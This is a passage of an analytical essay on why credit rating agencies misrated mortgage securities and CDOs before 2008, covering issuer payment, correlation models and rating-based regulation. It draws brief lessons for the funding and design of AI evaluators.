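Payment by issuers may also have given the agencies little reason to improve their models. Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006, when lenders' standards fell. In a 2000 email, Clarkson had argued against buying more data, saying he had seen nothing showing how much the spending would increase revenue.

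S&P bought data on about 640,000 loans in 2002 and another 2.9 million in 2005. But Frank Raiter, who ran its mortgage ratings until 2005, said that management did not give him the staff to use it properly. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that S&P often had 92% or more of the market already, and that "improving the model would not add to S&P's revenues".

The agencies had plenty of money. Their operating margins averaged 53% between 2000 and 2007, compared with 36% at Microsoft in 2007. When Michalek joined his group, its seven lawyers reviewed 40 to 60 deals a year, or six to nine each. In 2006 about twelve lawyers reviewed more than 600, or about fifty each. Gary Witt, a managing director in the CDO group, worked on improving its model at night and on weekends because deals took up the working day. Moody's adopted part of his proposal in June 2005. Witt thought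 at the time that Moody's was not spending nearly enough to get the ratings right, though he did not think they were wrong.

McDaniel told the senators that the market had grown faster than Moody's could fill open positions. That may well explain some of the overwork, but not why Moody's went four years without new loan data, which it could have bought at any time.

The issuer-pays arrangement is less clearly to blame for the neglect. In October 2007 Moody's chief credit officer wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades. An agency paid by investors who already owned the bonds might also have been slow to look for bad news. Any firm with a 92% market share may be tempted to save on research, whoever its customers are.

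### Why the trouble came thirty years late

The main objection to this view is that if payment by issuers corrupts ratings, it should have done so sooner and in more of the market. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, three decades before the failures, and the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better than those of mortgage securities. Skreta and Veldkamp raise this objection themselves, noting that upgrades had until recently been more common than downgrades.

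Charging issuers seems to have raised ratings from the start, but not by enough to cause a disaster. Moody's began charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both agencies rated, using Moody's rating of each bond as the benchmark for S&P's. This controls for changes in the bonds themselves, since both agencies were rating the same ones.

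While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, around 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The ratings rose for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from being generous. This is about as close to an experiment as the history of ratings offers, but it rests on one change at one firm. Something else may have changed at S&P at the same time, and its earlier ratings may have been too strict.

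Most companies sell bonds only now and then, so an agency loses little by offending one of them. But a few investment banks arranged mortgage securities and CDOs by the dozen, and an agency that refused one deal risked losing many later ones. In a 2001 performance review, Michalek was told to think of each deal as one piece of a larger relationship. These clients became more important during the boom, as structured finance grew from 36% of S&P's ratings revenue ($184 million) in 2002 to 48% ($561 million) in 2007.

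Research on other ratings has found similar results. He, Qian and Strahan, whose work Griffin and colleagues summarize, found that larger issuers of mortgage securities got more favorable ratings and that their bonds later did worse. Investors saw some of the risk and demanded higher yields on the larger issuers' bonds. *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (Kimes, 2011) covers a study of thirty years of Moody's ratings by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, who concluded that Moody's had rated private debt too generously compared with public bonds. They also found that ratings were more inflated for the kinds of bond that earned the agencies more.

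Complexity made things worse in a way that Skreta and Veldkamp's model doesn't cover. An arranger can restructure a CDO in an afternoon to suit a rating agency, while a company can't easily restructure itself. Arrangers had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating, and could change the deal until it would get the rating they wanted. Because the deals were new, ratings also depended more on the analysts' judgment, which gave bankers more to dispute.

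I find this reply mostly convincing, but it changes the claim.

On this account, payment by issuers was one cause of the failure, and it did harm mainly when combined with a few powerful repeat clients and products that outsiders could not easily judge. None of these studies includes an agency paid by investors that rated the same mortgage securities during the same boom, which would be the clearest test.

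### The inference for AI testing

On this view, the warning from 2008 applies to evaluators that AI developers choose and pay. The conditions that made issuer payment dangerous also exist in AI testing. A few developers build the most capable models and release new ones repeatedly, and outsiders find safety test results hard to check. A developer could commission several evaluations and publish the most reassuring one. An evaluator that depended on two or three such clients would have reason to soften a threshold that a competitor had already softened, or to make fewer comments, as Michalek did. Anyone who wants to rely on private evaluators therefore faces a serious question about how to pay them without discouraging strictness.

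This warning does not apply to a tax-funded body. CAISI and UK AISI collect no fees that depend on how well a model does, and a developer that dislikes a result cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere. Michalek ended his statement by asking Congress for rating agencies with both the incentive and the opportunity to "just say no". Someone who accepts his explanation should regard public funding as a large part of the solution, and should worry much less about relying on one government tester than about relying on several testers that compete for developers' business.

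## The view that they failed because they shared a wrong model

Public funding does not protect a tester from a bad method. Even if no bond seller had paid them, the agencies might have given AAA to bonds that later failed, because all three estimated risk in much the same way. An honest analyst using the same equations and knowing only recent decades of housing history might well have reached similar grades. This problem is called model monoculture, in which many decisions rely on the same method, so one error affects them all.

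The agencies used the same type of calculation and expected American house prices to keep rising. However, Griffin and colleagues found that the agencies' estimates of default correlation for the same CDO differed by more than half on average.

### From a pool of loans to a grade

Moody's published its method for rating mortgage pools in 1996. The staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used the company's documents to reconstruct how it rated subprime pools until late 2006.

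1. Analysts estimated the mean loss, which is the share of the pool's original balance that defaults would cost on average. A low credit score, a small down payment or missing proof of income raised the estimate, and so did a lender with a poor record. In one of the company's sample pools, loans that were ten percentage points larger relative to the value of the houses raised the mean loss from 2.96% to 4.76%.
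2. They assumed that actual losses would scatter around this mean along a lognormal curve, which has a hump at modest losses and a long, thin tail of large ones. They assumed less scatter for pools with many loans in many places.
3. They compared the curve with each tranche's cushion. If the pool loses $3 million and the cushion is $1 million, $2 million of the loss is unsupported. To get the tranche's expected loss, they multiplied every possible unsupported loss by its probability and added up the results.
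4. They worked out how far this expected loss would reduce the bond's yield, and looked up the matching grade in a table.

Any mistakes in this calculation carried over into the internal tool that Moody's adopted in 2001 for tranches below Aaa. The tool also treated a cushion equal to the pool's mean loss as enough for a B2 rating, which is well below investment grade. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, an annex to the 2017 settlement, the mortgage group understood that this was wrong.

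The grade of the safest tranche depends heavily on the first step. Suppose a pool has a mean loss of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.5%, and its top tranche starts to lose money when the pool's losses reach 22%. If we leave out the conversion to yields, the lognormal curve gives this tranche an expected loss of about 0.0015%, or $15 per $1 million, which just meets Moody's five-year limit for Aaa.

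Now suppose the true mean and standard deviation of the pool's losses are both twice what the analysts estimated. The average loss, 10%, is still less than half the cushion. But the tranche's expected loss is now about 0.17%, or $1,700 per $1 million, which is more than a hundred times the analysts' estimate, and the right grade is A2.

The mean was easy to misjudge because it depended on house prices. While prices rise, a borrower in trouble can usually sell the house or refinance, and a lender that forecloses gets most of its money back. Moody's based its loss estimates on past loans, and nominal house prices had not fallen across the United States since the Great Depression. Even careful study of recent loan records could not have shown how borrowers would behave in a national slump.

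In 2003 Moody's introduced a more elaborate model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics, or M3. Its designers used data on more than 500,000 mortgages. It ran every loan in a pool through 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. On average, house prices in these scenarios rose about 4% a year.

In 2003 M3 covered only large prime loans and Alt-A loans, so the 4% that people often cite to explain the whole disaster did not apply to subprime loans. Moody's phased in a subprime version in late 2006, after it had rated most of the subprime bonds that later failed. It had rated those bonds with the older method, which accounted for house prices mainly by adjusting for the prospects of each local market.

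Fitch's model had a similar weakness. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, retell an investment manager's account of a conference call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would rise by a low to mid single-digit percentage each year. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. A 2% fall, they said, might damage tranches rated as high as AA or AAA.

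S&P's mortgage ratings also failed. By 2009 it had downgraded 27% of the mortgage tranches from 2005 to 2007 that it had originally rated AAA ($660 billion of $2.5 trillion), according to Heitfield (2017).

### Why default correlation mattered so much

To rate a CDO, an agency also had to estimate how likely the bonds inside it were to fail together. The commission's staff explain why with an example adapted from Coval and colleagues. In the example, a CDO owns two bonds, each of which has a 50% chance of paying $1 and a 50% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The CDO sells a senior bond and a junior bond, each promising $1, and pays the senior holder first.

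The senior bond fails only if both of the bonds inside the CDO fail. If each of those bonds fails with probability 0.5, independently of the other, the senior bond fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two bonds always fail together, the senior bond fails with probability 0.5, so pooling has made it no safer than the bonds inside the CDO.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each bond defaults with probability p and the default correlation is ρ, both default with probability

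p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The table gives the senior bond's chance of failure for three values of p.

| Default probability of each bond | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.2 | Always together (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1% |

A mistake about correlation does the most harm when the bonds seem safe. Raising the correlation from zero to 0.2 makes the senior bond about 21 times as risky when the default probability is 1%, but only slightly riskier when it is 50%.

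Real CDOs held many bonds, so the agencies ran simulations. Moody's, S&P and Fitch each offered software based on a version of the same technique, the copula model. In each run, the program draws a random number for every bond, and a bond defaults if its number falls below a cutoff that matches its default probability. The program links the draws so that low ones tend to occur together. After thousands of runs, it counts how often losses reached each tranche.

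Someone had to set how strongly the program linked the draws, but too few mortgage securities had defaulted for anyone to measure this. Gary Witt, the former Moody's managing director, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company had no good model for these correlations, so it "made them up" by asking analysts in each group how closely related they thought the securities were.

In June 2005 Moody's replaced these guesses with estimates from a period when house prices were rising and few borrowers fell behind. It raised the correlation for two securities that came from the same region or had the same company collecting the payments, but other technical choices lowered the estimates again. As a result, Moody's treated two mortgage securities as less likely to fail together than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. The other agencies took a similar approach.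 In late 2008 Moody's adopted a correlation two to three times as high as the one it used before the crisis.

### What a second round of pooling does to an error

Coval and colleagues ran a simulation to measure how much damage such mistakes could do. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and its holder would recover half the money if it did. The default correlation within each pool was 0.2.

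They cut each pool into three tranches. The junior tranche took losses up to 6% of the pool, the middle tranche took losses between 6% and 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They then combined the 40 middle tranches into a second pool and cut it at the same points, much as an arranger built a CDO out of BBB mortgage tranches. Under the original assumptions, the middle tranches of the first pools earned BBB, while the middle and senior tranches of the second pool earned AAA.

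Next they kept the tranches fixed and changed the chance that the underlying bonds would default. The table gives the resulting grades, without pluses and minuses.

| Five-year default probability of the bonds | Senior tranche, first pooling | Middle tranche, first pooling | Senior tranche, second pooling | Middle tranche, second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the original assumption) | AAA | BBB | AAA | AAA |
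| 7.5% | AAA | B | AAA | BBB |
| 10% | A | CCC | AAA | Below the scale |
| 12.5% | BBB | CC | B | Below the scale |

An increase in the default probability from 5% to 7.5% would leave the underlying bonds in the BB range but cut the middle tranche of the second pooling from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche loses half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of the first pooling loses only about 0.01%. Errors in correlation have a similar effect. If the correlation within each pool is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the middle tranche of the second pooling drops from AAA to B.

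This fragility arises because the middle tranches are narrow. Half the money comes back after a default, so 12 defaults among a pool's 100 bonds leave its middle tranche untouched, and 24 wipe it out. A rise from 12 to 24 defaults in each pool would therefore make the second pool worthless.

The simulation also understated the risk of the second pooling. Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in one pool were unrelated to defaults in another, but 40 pools of American home loans all depend on the same housing market. They also varied only one assumption at a time, whereas in 2006 and 2007 default rates, recoveries and correlations all turned out worse than the agencies had expected.

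The CDO analysts took the mortgage ratings as given, so errors in those ratings made things worse. Moody's five-year table caps expected loss at 0.869% for a Baa2 bond and 4.6255% for a Ba2 bond. If the mortgage group gave a Baa2 to a bond that deserved a Ba2, the CDO group started with a loss estimate about a fifth of what it should have been, and the second pooling magnified the error.

Witt proposed testing this on a few CDOs by checking whether the assumptions behind their AAA ratings agreed with those behind the mortgage ratings. His superiors approved, but a contract dispute kept him from buying the software he needed.

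In March 2007, Moody's published a rough stress test of an imaginary CDO that held only subprime mortgage securities. In the test, 10% of those securities defaulted at once, with holders recovering 20% of their money, and the ratings of the rest fell by four notches. Moody's would then have to downgrade every bond the CDO had issued, and all those rated below AAA would become junk. Moody's described this as a hypothetical case, not a forecast.

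### How the 2006 bonds turned out

If the second round of pooling magnified the agencies' mistakes, top-rated CDO tranches should have done far worse than top-rated mortgage securities. The commission's staff tracked the bonds that Moody's rated in 2006.

| Issued in 2006 | Downgraded | Failed to pay promised principal |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities rated Aaa | About 80% | Just under 10% |
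| Mortgage securities rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| CDO tranches rated Aaa | Over 90% | About 80% |
| CDO tranches rated Baa | Over 90% | Over 90% |

The Aaa CDO tranches failed about eight times as often as the Aaa mortgage securities, and almost as often as the Baa mortgage securities that many CDOs had bought. This looks very much like the two-bond example with perfect correlation, where the senior bond is exactly as risky as the bonds inside the CDO. An impairment may be small, so these percentages don't measure how much money the holders lost.

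Hull and White (2010), in *The Risk of Tranches Created from Mortgages*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They used the agencies' own criteria to estimate how large the AAA tranches could reasonably have been. They found the AAA ratings on mortgage securities "not totally unreasonable", but could not justify those on CDOs made from the middle tranches.

A sound AAA rating allows for a very rare disaster, but the claim that one happened to come in 2007 is a weak defense of the agencies' CDO ratings. Suppose the Aaa tranches of a CDO were perfectly safe except in a national housing crash, when their holders would lose 40% of their money. To keep the expected loss below 0.0016%, the chance of such a crash within five years would have to be less than 1 in 25,000. The United States had been through a national fall in house prices in the 1930s, and nobody had data that could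 support so much confidence.

So an honest analyst might well have given AAA to too many mortgage securities, but should have balked at giving it to the CDOs. Anyone who tried a few different correlation assumptions could have seen how fragile the CDO ratings were.

### Whether the model was wrong because optimism paid

One objection to this view is that the mistakes were profitable, because they gave the agencies more AAA ratings to offer their clients. Coval and colleagues suggest that the agencies should have treated their assumptions as uncertain, and concede that far fewer bonds would then have earned AAA. In the two-bond example, suppose each bond has a 1% chance of default, and an analyst is 90% sure that the defaults are independent but thinks there is a 10% chance that the bonds always fail together. The senior bond's risk is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is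 about eleven times the risk if the analyst ignored that doubt.

The Justice Department's account documents a case of commercial pressure on the rating method itself. In March 2004, an internal memo warned that under its existing Aaa standard, Moody's might not be able to compete for synthetic CDOs, which consist of contracts that mimic bonds. The following month, a committee allowed analysts to use the geometric mean of the Aaa and Aa1 limits instead. On the five-year table, this raises the Aaa ceiling from 0.0016% to about 0.0052%, or from $16 to about $52 per $1 million.

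The minutes called the old standard "a serious business issue". They also gave the technical reason that the Aaa limit was far stricter than the record of corporate defaults warranted. By 2005 Moody's had authorized the looser limit for ordinary CDOs too. Many arrangers knew, but Moody's never announced it to investors.

This is good evidence of a commercial motive, but the change was small. When Moody's removed the looser limit from its software in 2010, it said the results became about half a notch stricter. Its downgrades of mortgage securities, CDOs and similar bonds averaged 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Much of the failure must therefore have had other causes, though these could include the wider adjustments that Griffin and Tang found at S&P.

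The evidence on correlations is more mixed. While developing its new assumptions, Moody's tested them on four CDOs. Expected losses fell for the two that held mortgage securities, stayed about the same for one with varied contents, and rose for one made of other CDOs. If managers had wanted higher ratings everywhere, they would hardly have accepted the last result. But in February 2005 CDO managers noted by email that the change had apparently made Moody's "more competitive", and CDOs full of mortgage securities were about to boom.

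Finding people who made the same mistake without the same reason to make it helps separate error from motive. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) is a useful case. Congress created it in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the center of American mortgage finance. OFHEO had to develop a stress test of whether they had enough capital to survive ten bad years. Neither company could switch to a more lenient supervisor.

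The test took effect in 2002, and both companies passed easily every quarter until June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO had fitted its model to loans from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. In the test's stress scenario, house prices rose for the first ten quarters, then fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with an actual fall of almost 18% on the same index.

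When Frame and colleagues refitted the model with newer loans, its default forecasts began to climb in 2005. With some extra variables and the house prices that actually followed, the test would have shown a capital shortage by the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue.

OFHEO did face pressure, though. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year. Congress also required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to repeat it, which made the test slow and awkward to change. The case shows that a tester can make this mistake without competing for fees, but not what a tester under no pressure would have done.

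The investment banks made the mistake with their own money. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS arranged CDOs and kept large amounts of the supposedly safest tranches because they believed their models. AIG also used its own model to decide how much CDO insurance to sell. A bank that knew its AAA bonds were bad would have tried to get rid of them. This argument is weaker for individual bankers, whose bonuses depended on how many deals they completed rather than how the bonds performed years later.

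Some people did change their minds in time. AIG began cutting back its insurance of subprime CDOs in the spring of 2006. Gary Gorton, the Yale professor who had designed AIG's model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he found it odd that securities firms kept taking these risks, given what AIG had seen and concluded.

The CDO group at Moody's also rated collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from loans to companies, and issuers paid for those ratings too. Froeba (2010), who had led the CLO team, told the commission that most CLOs had been highly stable throughout the crisis. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, neither payment by issuers nor the general technique of pooling and simulation can explain the collapse of mortgage CDOs on its own. The trouble came from applying that technique to tranches that all depended on house prices.

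The timing of their ratings counts against the agencies. In October 2006 Moody's Economy.com, a sister company of the ratings business, forecast house price crashes in nearly 20 metropolitan areas and said national prices would probably fall in 2007. By February 27, 2007, an index based on the cost of insuring recent BBB mortgage securities had fallen from 100 to 67, which meant that investors expected many of them to default. Yet Moody's rated $51 billion of CDOs after its own mass downgrade of July 10, and gave 88% of that amount an Aaa rating.

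The best evidence on whether the error was honest would be a complete record of the assumptions analysts tried and why they rejected some of them. Motive would explain the error if they regularly chose whatever allowed the most AAA bonds, but not if they chose what best fitted the data they had. The trial on four CDOs is a small part of that record. On what is known, honest error is a good explanation for many mortgage ratings up to 2005 but a poor one for CDO ratings in 2007. By then the agencies had been warned, and going on as before was profitable.

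### The inference for AI testing

A shared method can fail no matter how the tester is funded. CAISI and UK AISI have no clients to lose, but OFHEO had none either. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 sets one threshold for every developer's models. If the benchmark leaves out a kind of hacking that new models have learned, those models may all fall below the threshold, even if everyone at the agencies acts honestly.

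A company that builds a product on an AI model may take the government's test result as given, as CDO analysts did with mortgage ratings, and test only what it has added. Any mistake in the first assessment then carries over into the second. Someone who accepts this explanation of 2008 would want AI testers to state how uncertain their results are and to revise their tests regularly based on what people manage to do with models after release.

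## The view that they failed because regulators built ratings into the rules

By 2007, American regulators had spent more than seventy years writing ratings into the rules for banks, insurers, securities firms and money market funds. A bank needed a rating of at least BBB to buy a bond, and could hold the bond with much less of its shareholders' money at stake if it was rated AAA. A wrong rating could do more harm because firms had to act on it. People who blame these rules think the rules also kept the agencies in business however poor their ratings were.

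### Selling a license

This argument predates the crisis. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, Partnoy (1999) asked why rating agencies were becoming richer and more important even though their downgrades often came after the bad news was public. He argued that they had moved from selling information to selling "regulatory licenses", the legal advantages that come with a good rating.

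Partnoy illustrates this with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that grades meat. As long as shoppers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate or nobody will pay for them. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved grader. Shoppers now need the seal whether or not they trust it. The company can give the seal to meat full of fat and filler, as long as the department doesn't withdraw its approval.

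The economist Lawrence White developed a later version. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, he argues that regulators handed their own judgments about safety to private firms and so gave ratings "the force of law". Partnoy's version explains why ratings got worse, while White's mainly explains why bad ratings did so much damage. White (2010) concludes in *Markets* that the rules virtually guaranteed serious consequences whenever the three agencies made mistakes.

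### Seventy years of rules

The first formal rule dates from September 1931, when many banks owned bonds that had lost much of their market value. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them keep bonds rated BBB or better on their books at the price they had paid, but required them to write off part of the loss on lower-rated bonds. A bank that had paid $1 million for a BBB bond now worth $700,000 could still report it at $1 million.

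In February 1936 the Comptroller barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. According to Partnoy, this excluded more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that the agencies' record did not justify giving them such power. By May the Comptroller was assuring bankers in California that he did not intend to delegate their responsibility to the rating services, but the rule stayed. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after companies sold them, but now companies wanted a rating before the sale.

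Insurance regulators followed in 1951, when their national association set up an office to grade the bonds that insurers held. The office treated bonds rated Baa or better as investment grade, and insurers' capital requirements came to depend on its grades. Capital here means the money a firm's owners have at risk, which absorbs losses before anyone else's. By the late 1990s an insurer needed capital equal to 0.3% of a bond's value if the bond was rated A- or better, 1% if it was in the BBB range, and 30% if it was in or near default.

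The SEC adopted a similar rule for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities, in June 1975. When a firm calculated its capital, it had to deduct a percentage of each bond's value, called a haircut, based on the bond's rating. Anyone could have set up a rating agency and sold AAA ratings, so the SEC counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, and gave that status to Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

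The SEC never defined the requirements for becoming an NRSRO and did not explain its decisions. It admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. White argues that this made the SEC a barrier to competition. Investors had little use for a rating without legal effect, so bond sellers had little reason to pay for one. Other regulators adopted the NRSRO category too, and by 1999 Partnoy had found more than 1,000 references to it in securities regulation alone.

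Money market funds show how strongly such a rule can move a market. These funds buy commercial paper, which is short-term company debt. After several companies defaulted on theirs, the SEC proposed in July 1990 that a fund hold no more than 5% of its assets in paper with less than the top rating, and the limit took effect in 1991. Partnoy reports that Crabbe and Post found the funds' holdings of this second-tier paper fell from $24.7 billion in late 1989 to $23 million in December 1991. Companies with second-tier ratings also had to pay more to borrow, as the gap between their interest rates and those of top-rated companies grew from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points.

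The rule was not the only cause. Holdings had already fallen to $13.8 billion in the first half of 1990, before the SEC proposed the limit, and a recession was making investors nervous. But the funds later cut their holdings almost to zero, even though the rule still allowed them 5%. The official line between good and mediocre paper may have influenced fund managers beyond what the law required, perhaps because they didn't want to explain to customers why they held mediocre paper.

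### What an AAA was worth to a bank

The most important rule for mortgage securities came in November 2001, when federal banking regulators tied the capital that banks had to hold against securitized bonds to the bonds' ratings. The basic requirement was 8% of a bond's value, which they scaled up or down by a risk weight.

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|---|
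| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

Suppose a bank is choosing between two mortgage securities, each costing $100 million. Its own analysts think they are equally risky, but one is rated AAA and the other BBB. The bank must hold $6.4 million more capital against the BBB bond. If its shareholders expect a return of 12% a year and it can borrow at 4%, each dollar of capital costs eight cents a year more than a borrowed dollar, so the BBB bond costs $512,000 a year more to hold. The bank should therefore prefer the AAA bond even if it pays half a percentage point less interest.

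On a $500 million tranche, the saving would be about $2.6 million a year. The agencies charged a one-time fee of at most slightly over $1 million to rate a whole deal. An arranger could afford that fee even if investors learned nothing from the rating.

The rule also let banks take on more risk. With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $100 million of the BBB bonds or $500 million of the AAA ones. If both kinds lost 2% of their value, the BBB portfolio would lose $2 million and the AAA portfolio $10 million, more than the bank's capital.

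CDOs made this easy to exploit. A bank needed about $6.1 million of capital to hold $76 million of BBB mortgage tranches. If an arranger pooled $100 million of such tranches and got 76% of the new bonds rated AAA, a bank could hold the $76 million of AAA bonds with only $1.2 million of capital.

### Buyers who did not need accuracy

An agency that gives out bad ratings should ordinarily lose customers. Rules that rely on ratings weaken this pressure, because a buyer who wants lower capital charges benefits as much from an inflated rating as from a correct one, at least until the bond defaults.

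Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, warned the SEC about this in 1995. According to Partnoy, McGuire described agencies lowering their standards so that insurers could buy junk bonds without the usual capital charge. The agency and the banker earned their fees, the borrower sold its debt and the insurer got its bond. The insurers knew what they were buying, and McGuire explained that an agency lost no credibility this way "because there is no one to be misled".

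McGuire had an interest in the matter, since Moody's might have expected to do well without official protection. But he was criticizing rules that made his own firm money, so he is more believable than most witnesses.

Rules based on ratings also encourage buyers to pick the riskiest of the bonds that the rules treat alike. An insurer in the late 1990s needed the same 0.3% of capital for an A- bond as for an AAA bond. If the A- bond paid 0.6 percentage points more, an insurer with $100 million to invest could earn an extra $600,000 a year without holding more capital. Mortgage securities and CDOs suited this demand because their AAA tranches usually paid more than AAA corporate bonds. Gilbert Harold, who wrote a study of bond ratings in 1938, thought that investors confined to the highest grades would look elsewhere for better returns, and that this might stimulate "real estate mortgages,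 etc."

### When the license becomes worth more than the information

Opp, Opp and Harris, in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, modeled an agency whose ratings both inform investors and bring regulatory advantages. They found that rules favoring highly rated bonds always increase the number of such bonds, and can make ratings more or less informative depending on the circumstances. But if the advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings.

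A simplified example shows why. Suppose 100 companies want to sell bonds, 60 of them sound and 40 not. An agency can spend $20 million to find out which are sound. A sound company gains $1 million from an AAA rating that investors believe, because it can borrow more cheaply. The rating also brings a regulatory benefit, whether or not investors believe it. The agency's fee equals the company's whole gain.

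An agency that investigates can sell 60 AAAs at the higher price. If it gives all 100 companies an AAA without investigating, investors will realize the grade means nothing, but the agency can still charge every company for the regulatory benefit.

| Regulatory benefit of an AAA, per company | Agency's profit if it investigates | Agency's profit if it rates everyone AAA |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | None |
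| $0.5 million | $70 million | $50 million |
| $1.5 million | $130 million | $150 million |

Once the regulatory benefit exceeds $1 million per company, investigating no longer pays, even if the agency fools nobody. If the bonds' complexity raises the cost of investigating to $40 million, the threshold falls to $0.5 million. This may partly explain why the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up better than those of CDOs, even though both brought legal advantages.

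### Testing the value of official status

Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found a good way to measure the value of legal status alone. In February 2003 the SEC recognized a fourth major agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS already rated many of the same bonds as the other three, so investors could see its opinions before and after the decision. The decision made its ratings count under the rules.

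After the SEC approved DBRS, bond yields moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. If DBRS rated a company one notch higher than the other agencies did, the company's borrowing cost fell by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt. The effect came mostly from ratings that were better than the other agencies'. If the approval had simply persuaded investors that DBRS was competent, its less favorable ratings should have raised yields in the same way. The effect was also larger near the border between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most.

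This shows that companies and investors valued the license, but not that the license made ratings worse. In *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014) tested whether ratings got worse after the SEC's rule of June 1975. They compared corporate bonds that Moody's had rated before the rule with bonds it rated between July 1975 and December 1978, and counted how many in each group had defaulted by the end of 1987.

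About 2.2% of the earlier bonds defaulted, and the rate for the later bonds was 4.28 percentage points higher. The gap narrowed but remained when Behr and colleagues compared only bonds with the same rating. Later bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment grade, were also considerably more likely to be downgraded to junk, as one would expect if Moody's had become more lenient in giving borderline bonds an investment-grade rating.

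Payment by issuers does not easily explain this, because the study uses only Moody's ratings and Moody's had begun charging issuers in 1970. Behr and colleagues also repeated the test with false dates for the rule and found no similar results. The comparison is still imperfect because the earlier group includes bonds already on the market for some time, while the later group consists of new ones, and new borrowers may have differed in ways that the ratings and the study's controls did not capture.

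The decline was also limited. Lower ratings from Moody's were still followed by default more often than higher ones, so the ratings remained informative. Partnoy had written that the agencies no longer needed much of a reputation for quality. The evidence supports the weaker hypothesis of Behr and colleagues, which they call "not so bold", that official status weakened the incentive to be accurate without removing it.

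### Power without much liability

An agency whose customers can't easily leave might still be careful if it could be sued or if a regulator checked its work. Before 2008, both threats were weak. Companies that sell securities to the public must file a document describing the securities, and experts named in it can be liable if their part is misleading. The SEC exempted NRSROs from this liability for their ratings.

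The agencies also argued in court that a rating is an opinion, like a newspaper editorial, and that the First Amendment protects it. White points out that this argument fits oddly with the rules. S&P printed a warning on its ratings telling users not to rely on them when making investment decisions, while federal regulations barred state savings associations from owning corporate bonds that lacked an investment-grade rating.

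Congress passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act in September 2006. The Act set out a proper procedure for becoming an NRSRO and gave the SEC power to inspect the agencies, but barred the SEC from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. By the time the SEC's rules under the Act took effect in June 2007, the agencies had already rated most of the mortgage securities that later failed.

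Congress left the legal force of ratings in place while barring the SEC from asking whether the agencies' methods deserved it. There was a respectable reason for the bar. A regulator that prescribed rating methods could have made the agencies' models more alike, and politicians might have pressed it to go easy on favored borrowers. Manns, in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform*, blames the agencies in particular because federal and state laws had made them gatekeepers and they faced too little accountability for how they did the job. Bradshaw (2020), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, argues for making it easier to sue them because their official role is unlikely to disappear.

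### Downgrades that force everyone to act

Once a rule or contract depends on a rating, a downgrade can set off many sales or payments at once. The regulation on savings associations forbade them to "acquire or retain" corporate bonds below investment grade. An association that owned a BBB- bond had to get rid of it after a one-notch downgrade, even if its managers thought the agency was wrong. If many holders face the same rule, they all have to sell together, and most of the likely buyers are under the same restriction.

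The bond insurer MBIA is an example of how this works with contracts. In June 2008 Moody's cut MBIA's rating five notches, from Aaa to A2. MBIA then faced demands for more than $7 billion in collateral and early repayments under contracts that depended on the higher rating, and it had enough assets to cover them.

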